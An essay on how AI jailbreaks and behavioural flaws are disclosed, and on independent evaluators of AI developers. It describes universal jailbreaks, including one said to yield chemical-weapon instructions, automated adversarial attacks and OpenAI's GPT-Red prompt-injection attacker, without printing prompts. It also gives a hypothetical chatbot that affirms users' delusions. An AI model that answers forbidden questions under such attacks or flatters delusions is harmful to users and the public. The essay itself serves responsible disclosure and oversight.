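In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe trying the feedback tools that Google offers instead of a jailbreak bounty. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and choose a label such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but they had nowhere to explain how the jailbreak worked and got no acknowledgment. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

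Google says content problems take long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right, since a filter may stop a reported technique within days, but Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested by adapting their attacks. A quick block still seems worth having, and the developer can't build one without knowing about the jailbreak.

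Anthropic's disclosure rules depend on the subject. Its biology bounty requires a confidentiality agreement. Anyone can use a separate, unpaid channel to report a jailbreak that gets Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking, but they may also warn other developers, and may publish after agreeing on a date with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the channel opened after reports that the US government had suspended access to the model over a jailbreak. Anthropic may also think biological jailbreaks are more dangerous to reveal.

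Developers also disagree about which jailbreaks are serious. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks used in hacking. Reviewers consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that helped a model discover Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have rated highly in December 2021. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects that flaw. The scale is useful for comparing hacking jailbreaks, but it doesn't cover other problems, such as bad advice.

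British officials have also concentrated on attacks. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, considers how far software disclosure can be adapted to "safeguard bypasses", which include jailbreaks. In *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, Rowe reports that the two agencies distinguish bounty programs for bypasses from disclosure programs. The agencies want developers to have sound security and a mature way of handling reports before starting either kind of program.

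According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the agencies recommend that each program have a clear scope, address known weaknesses before it opens, and give each report an identifier for tracking. They warn that sorting reports could be a lot of work and that having a program doesn't make a model safe. They leave open how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model will be used. Their advice would help someone running a jailbreak program, but it offers little to a person whose chatbot behaves badly without any attack.

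### Transluce's two kinds of flaw

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers both cases in rules for its own staff. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioral flaws. A reproducible problem counts as a security vulnerability if it passes all three parts of a test:

1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
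2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
3. A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly make it.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about ordinary software vulnerabilities and a small minority of weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and failures that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the system is publicly available, Transluce normally publishes within 60 days of that notice, a month sooner than Google Project Zero's usual deadline. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

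Most problems that Transluce finds in models' behavior and safeguards fall into the second category, which includes flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to tell the developer about these problems in advance. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the waiting period, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

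The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good, especially about open-weight models that nobody can patch.
- It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can later check whether a fix works.
- It may give no advance notice to a developer that offers no safe harbor or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers.
- A confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its usual rules.
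- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The confidentiality exception could matter a great deal because an evaluator often needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer can require confidentiality in return. Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy in such cases, but outsiders may have no way to check whether it does.

The third part of the test is also hard to apply, because a developer may be able to block a reported jailbreak without removing the weakness that made it possible. If a fix had to remove the weakness, very few jailbreaks would pass the test, yet Transluce gives universal jailbreaks as an example. So "fix" presumably includes a filter that stops the reported technique.

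OpenAI, Anthropic and Transluce all consider whether a fix is available, but they draw different conclusions when it isn't. OpenAI is less likely to pay for the report, Anthropic may rate the jailbreak as more severe, and Transluce has less reason to delay publication. These positions are compatible, because a problem that nobody can fix soon may be very serious even if keeping it secret for 60 days won't help the developer much.

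### A jailbreak that works on many topics

Suppose a Transluce researcher finds a prompt that gets a hosted model to answer 46 of 50 forbidden questions about subjects such as malware and poisons. This jailbreak passes all three parts of the test. The result is reproducible and hardly anyone would defend it, criminals could use the prompt the day they saw it, and the developer could train a filter to recognize the technique.

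Transluce tells the developer on 1 September and includes enough examples to reproduce the problem. It then finds that the prompt also works on two competitors' models. It can warn both, but it may decide not to warn one that has a history of threatening researchers. Withholding the warning would punish the company but also leave its users less protected, so I expect Transluce would hesitate if the jailbreak was dangerous.

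The 60 days end on 31 October. If the developer has a filter that works but also blocks many harmless questions, it might ask for two more weeks, and Transluce could agree. Otherwise, Transluce would normally publish what it found. It could leave out the dangerous answers and hold back some of its prompts to test the filter.

If the model had open weights, advance notice would achieve less. The developer could improve the next version and warn companies that host the current one, but people with their own copies could keep using the jailbreak. Transluce might therefore withhold the details for much longer than 60 days.

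### A chatbot that encourages delusions

Suppose Transluce tests how a chatbot responds to people who are losing touch with reality. In one test, a simulated user says that the neighbors are sending messages through a lamp. The chatbot is sympathetic at first, then agrees, and eventually helps the user look for hidden meanings. It encourages the delusion in 36 of 200 such conversations, or 18%.

Most people would consider this harmful, but it is harder to define than a jailbreak because reviewers may disagree about when a kind reply becomes encouragement. It clearly fails the second part of the test, since nobody is attacking the chatbot. It probably fails the third part too, because training the model to disagree more often might make it dismiss people who really do have a problem with their neighbors. This is a behavioral flaw, so Transluce has to decide whether advance notice would do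 any good.

Suppose 500 people in this condition talk to the chatbot every day. At the rate found in the test, it would encourage 90 of them a day, or 5,400 harmful conversations over 60 days. If a public warning led users or their families to prevent one in ten, there would be 540 fewer. A criminal would gain almost nothing from reading the report. If the developer is unlikely to fix the chatbot within 60 days, waiting to publish would protect the developer's reputation more than its users.

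If the jailbreak were published immediately, criminals could use it at once, and the model's users could do little to protect themselves. Only the developer can quickly make the jailbreak less useful.

Transluce could still send the developer its delusion findings a day or two before publishing them, so that the company could point out mistakes. It would have a much stronger reason to give the company advance notice if the behavior had started with last week's update and the developer could restore the older version overnight.

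## Should attacks on AI models be published?

Publishing an attack on an AI model can show users, regulators and other researchers how the model behaves, but it can also give a working attack to people who could not have found one themselves. Researchers can often keep most of the benefit by announcing the weakness and withholding the prompts. They can make that choice freely only if they don't need the developer's permission to test. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators examine their unreleased work, but kept the right to redact what the evaluators publish.

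### What publication achieves

If a researcher publishes a jailbreak for a chatbot that many schools have bought, the schools can supervise pupils more closely or buy something else, and a regulator can check whether the company's safety claims were true. To do this, they need to know which product failed, on which subjects and how often, but they don't need the prompt.

Publication also puts pressure on a developer that ignores private reports. An announcement without details is easier to dismiss, as software vendors did in the years before full disclosure. A researcher who withholds the details could ask a body that both sides trust, such as a government testing institute, to confirm the attack works by rerunning it.

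Withholding the prompts is a bigger problem when other researchers want to check the claim. If a paper reports only that an attack worked on 80 of 100 questions, readers can't tell whether the answers were dangerous or nonsense. Publishing the scoring rules and a few harmless answers would help, but readers would still have to take a lot on trust.

Published attacks also help people test defenses. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defenses they examined, partly by building on methods that other researchers had described. An explanation of why an attack works is far more useful to a developer than a list of prompts, but it also helps attackers write new prompts.

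### When there is no patch

Many weaknesses in AI models have no patch that researchers could wait for before publishing. Attackers also may not need to write code, because a jailbreak can be a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chat window. Withholding the prompt therefore prevents more misuse than withholding exploit code usually does.

An invented example shows what the researcher has to weigh. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a hosted model if they could. Five of them can find the jailbreak unaided, 20 could find it after hearing that it exists, and all 1,000 could copy it. The developer blocks it faster when more people know:

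| What the researcher does | People able to attack | Days until the developer blocks it | Person-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells only the developer | 5 | 60 | 300 |
| Announces the weakness without the prompt | 20 | 15 | 300 |
| Publishes the prompt | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In this example, the announcement does no better than silence, because it quadruples the number of attackers but also makes the developer respond four times as fast. The announcement would be much better if the developer would otherwise have ignored a private report for a year. With an open-weight model, pressure on the developer does little for current users, and every additional attacker may be able to use the jailbreak indefinitely.

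Counting attackers is also a poor way to judge the risk of publishing when one attacker could cause mass harm, for example with instructions for a biological weapon. Researchers can easily leave out the model's dangerous answers, since hardly any reader needs them and a specialist can confirm that they were dangerous. Leaving out the prompt matters too, even if the paper demonstrates it only on harmless topics, because a universal jailbreak that makes a model swear may also make it answer questions about weapons.

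### Hobbyists, academics and GPT-Red

Hobbyists usually publish everything they find, as Inie and colleagues' interviewees did. This probably caused little harm just after ChatGPT's release, because a jailbroken chatbot couldn't do much that a search engine couldn't. Publishing everything is harder to justify now that models can find serious flaws in widely used software.

Some academics notify developers before publishing. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues showed that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later, treating the problem like an ordinary software flaw.

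A fixed waiting period makes less sense when nobody knows how to repair the weakness. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues described an automatic way to produce jailbreaks. They shared early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, then published the method and code. They argued that the method was simple, that similar ones had already appeared, and that any determined team would find it. Tomlinson defended a book about lockpicking in much the same way in 1853. The argument is convincing for determined teams, but it doesn't cover people who could run the code and would never have written it.

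Developers often keep their best attacks to themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model that searches for prompt injections in the company's other models. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (2026) explains that OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks and the defenders earned them for stopping attacks, so each side had to keep improving. The training included some of OpenAI's largest computing runs. OpenAI used the results to make GPT-5.6 harder to attack, and says GPT-Red is too dangerous to release.

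The case for secrecy is stronger for GPT-Red than for a single jailbreak. A jailbreak may become useless once the developer blocks it, but GPT-Red could then invent another. Still, withholding GPT-Red may leave other companies' users at risk. Constantin reports that GPT-Red found a class of attack that OpenAI's team had never seen, and attacks on one company's model often work on another's. The team described the attack in general terms to MIT Technology Review, so other developers know what to look for. But they can't use GPT-Red to test their models for it, and outsiders can't check how well GPT-Red works. OpenAI could address both problems by running GPT-Red against other companies' models at their request, without giving anyone a copy.

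### Publishing from inside a company

A hobbyist who publishes a jailbreak may lose an account, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to study unreleased models, training data or internal records.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined GPT-4 and Claude before their release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says this work should not be called an audit. METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found.

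METR's terms had improved by early 2026, when it ran a pilot with four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and could redact non-public information. METR sent them its draft a week ahead as notice, but didn't ask for their approval. Any company could still withdraw, which would be tempting for one that expected a bad result.

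In October, Anthropic went further and began embedding outside evaluators, who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps some information private because that information could help malicious people or be commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

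Three weeks later, METR published its first major results under these terms in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

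METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to say that there were redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

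METR also published a disagreement with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. So the right to publish has some value, but readers can't examine much of the evidence they would need to judge who is correct about the threshold.

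Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this kind of problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that the science is too young for outsiders to rely on experts' verdicts. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can issue a short opinion because accountants broadly agree on the rules, but AI evaluators are still working out what to measure.

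Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that they were necessary to get the report at all. He wants Congress to obtain the full version, which seems a sensible compromise because lawmakers and their advisers could examine the evidence without Anthropic's competitors seeing it.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November. The company chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

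A delay can protect users while OpenAI fixes a weakness, but it can also make a report much less useful. If OpenAI releases a new model every two months and a report comes out three months late, customers will read about a model that many of them no longer use. An assessor can presumably refuse a request for delay, but may not want to if it hopes for an invitation next year.

### The open letter and AEF-1

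Evaluators have tried to agree on terms that they can all demand. On 18 September 2026, an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asked all leading AI companies to embed outside evaluators and set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find.
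2. Each company should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will continue after they publish them.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior staff who assess risk, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

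The letter allows temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. "Intellectual property" could cover a lot, including much of what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, so the time limit may matter more than the list of reasons. If METR could publish the missing evidence a year later, other researchers could at least check whether its judgment was sound.

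| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|
| METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | METR couldn't share its findings outside the companies | Not needed, because nothing was public |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | No approval of the draft, but companies could withdraw | Non-public information |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | No veto | Non-public information, but METR may disclose that redactions were made |
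| OpenAI's four assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI may ask for a delay | Confidential information |
| The open letter's minimum | Evaluators have full editorial control | Temporary, for listed reasons only |

The letter came out with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Many of the others run or work for evaluators, which would benefit from greater access and secure funding. This interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and the letter also asks companies to give more access to independent researchers who work off-site.

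The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of 12 organizations. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs it. In December 2025, nine months before the letter, the forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to the standard, which covers independence, access and transparency. An evaluator can publish the completed checklist with its report so readers can see the conditions it worked under. For example, the checklist covers whether anyone on the team also works for the company or a direct competitor. The letter names METR, Transluce and the biosecurity organization SecureBio as early adopters.

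### How independent are the evaluators?

Critics doubt that these organizations are independent enough to be trusted with evidence that nobody else can see. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces where the forum's members get their money and staff. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also give to charities, many of which are connected with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The charities fund evaluators, and people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Page Hedley, for example, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then ran the AI program at the charity Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, a member of the forum.

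Bak-Coleman doesn't accuse any of these people of dishonesty. He asks how the public would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and their investors' charities had paid for the inspectors. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

The oil comparison shows why appearances matter, but it is less helpful for predicting which way the evaluators might lean. Many of their donors give because they fear that AI could kill everyone, which might make an evaluator too alarmed about powerful models or too little interested in ordinary harms such as bias. That alarm might also suit a company that wants investors to think its models are powerful. For example, METR's finding that progress had doubled could please shareholders as well as worry the public.

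Shared donors and staff could also weaken the letter's second condition. Suppose four evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious problem. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is about 0.8%. If they tend to miss the same problems, that chance could be as high as 30%, and hiring a fifth evaluator from the same circle would barely help.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) criticizes METR more bluntly. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced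 the detailed terms, but a promise not to veto reports doesn't oblige the company to invite METR back.

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies have given it free access to models. METR says on its website that it is funded by donations, reduces conflicts of interest where it can, and discloses the rest in its reports. Its public disagreement with Anthropic about a threshold is some evidence that it doesn't simply tell companies what they want to hear, though one polite disagreement isn't a very demanding test.

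After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the project contacted him informally and pointed him to AEF-1, which was the closest the AI Evaluator Forum came to replying. He read the standard and published a second criticism on 3 December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), which argues that AEF-1 has large gaps.

The clearest gap is in the employment question, which covers only whether staff work for the company now. It misses someone who left last month, recently finished a consulting job or is waiting for an offer. Scientific journals usually ask about the past few years, and PNAS asks about the past 48 months. METR could truthfully answer "No" even though one of its evaluators who assessed Anthropic was discussing a job there.

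METR had disclosed those job talks in the same report, which is how Bak-Coleman could cite them. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts of interest, so an honest evaluator may reveal more than the checklist asks for. But a checklist is most useful when an evaluator would rather not disclose something, and the forum could add "in the past four years, or under discussion" to it in one line.

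AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, though it does bar the company under evaluation from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prevent the assessment. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that an investment doesn't prove control. The American Heart Association, which writes medical guidelines, lets panelists with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected. An evaluator could similarly keep employees with conflicts of interest out of the final judgment.

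Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to reveal their donors' stakes in AI companies, and that it can't stop a company from using future access as a reward. Better disclosure would largely solve the first problem. The second is harder, because readers who knew all about an evaluator's finances still wouldn't know what it had left out in the hope of getting access again.

Money is easier to deal with than access. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators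 may see or how they should report it. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies currently choose their own.

A clearinghouse could pay an evaluator without asking Anthropic or OpenAI, but it couldn't let anyone into their offices unless a law or contract required the companies to allow it. Evaluators have more freedom with open-weight models because they can download them. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without either company's involvement, so neither could redact the results.
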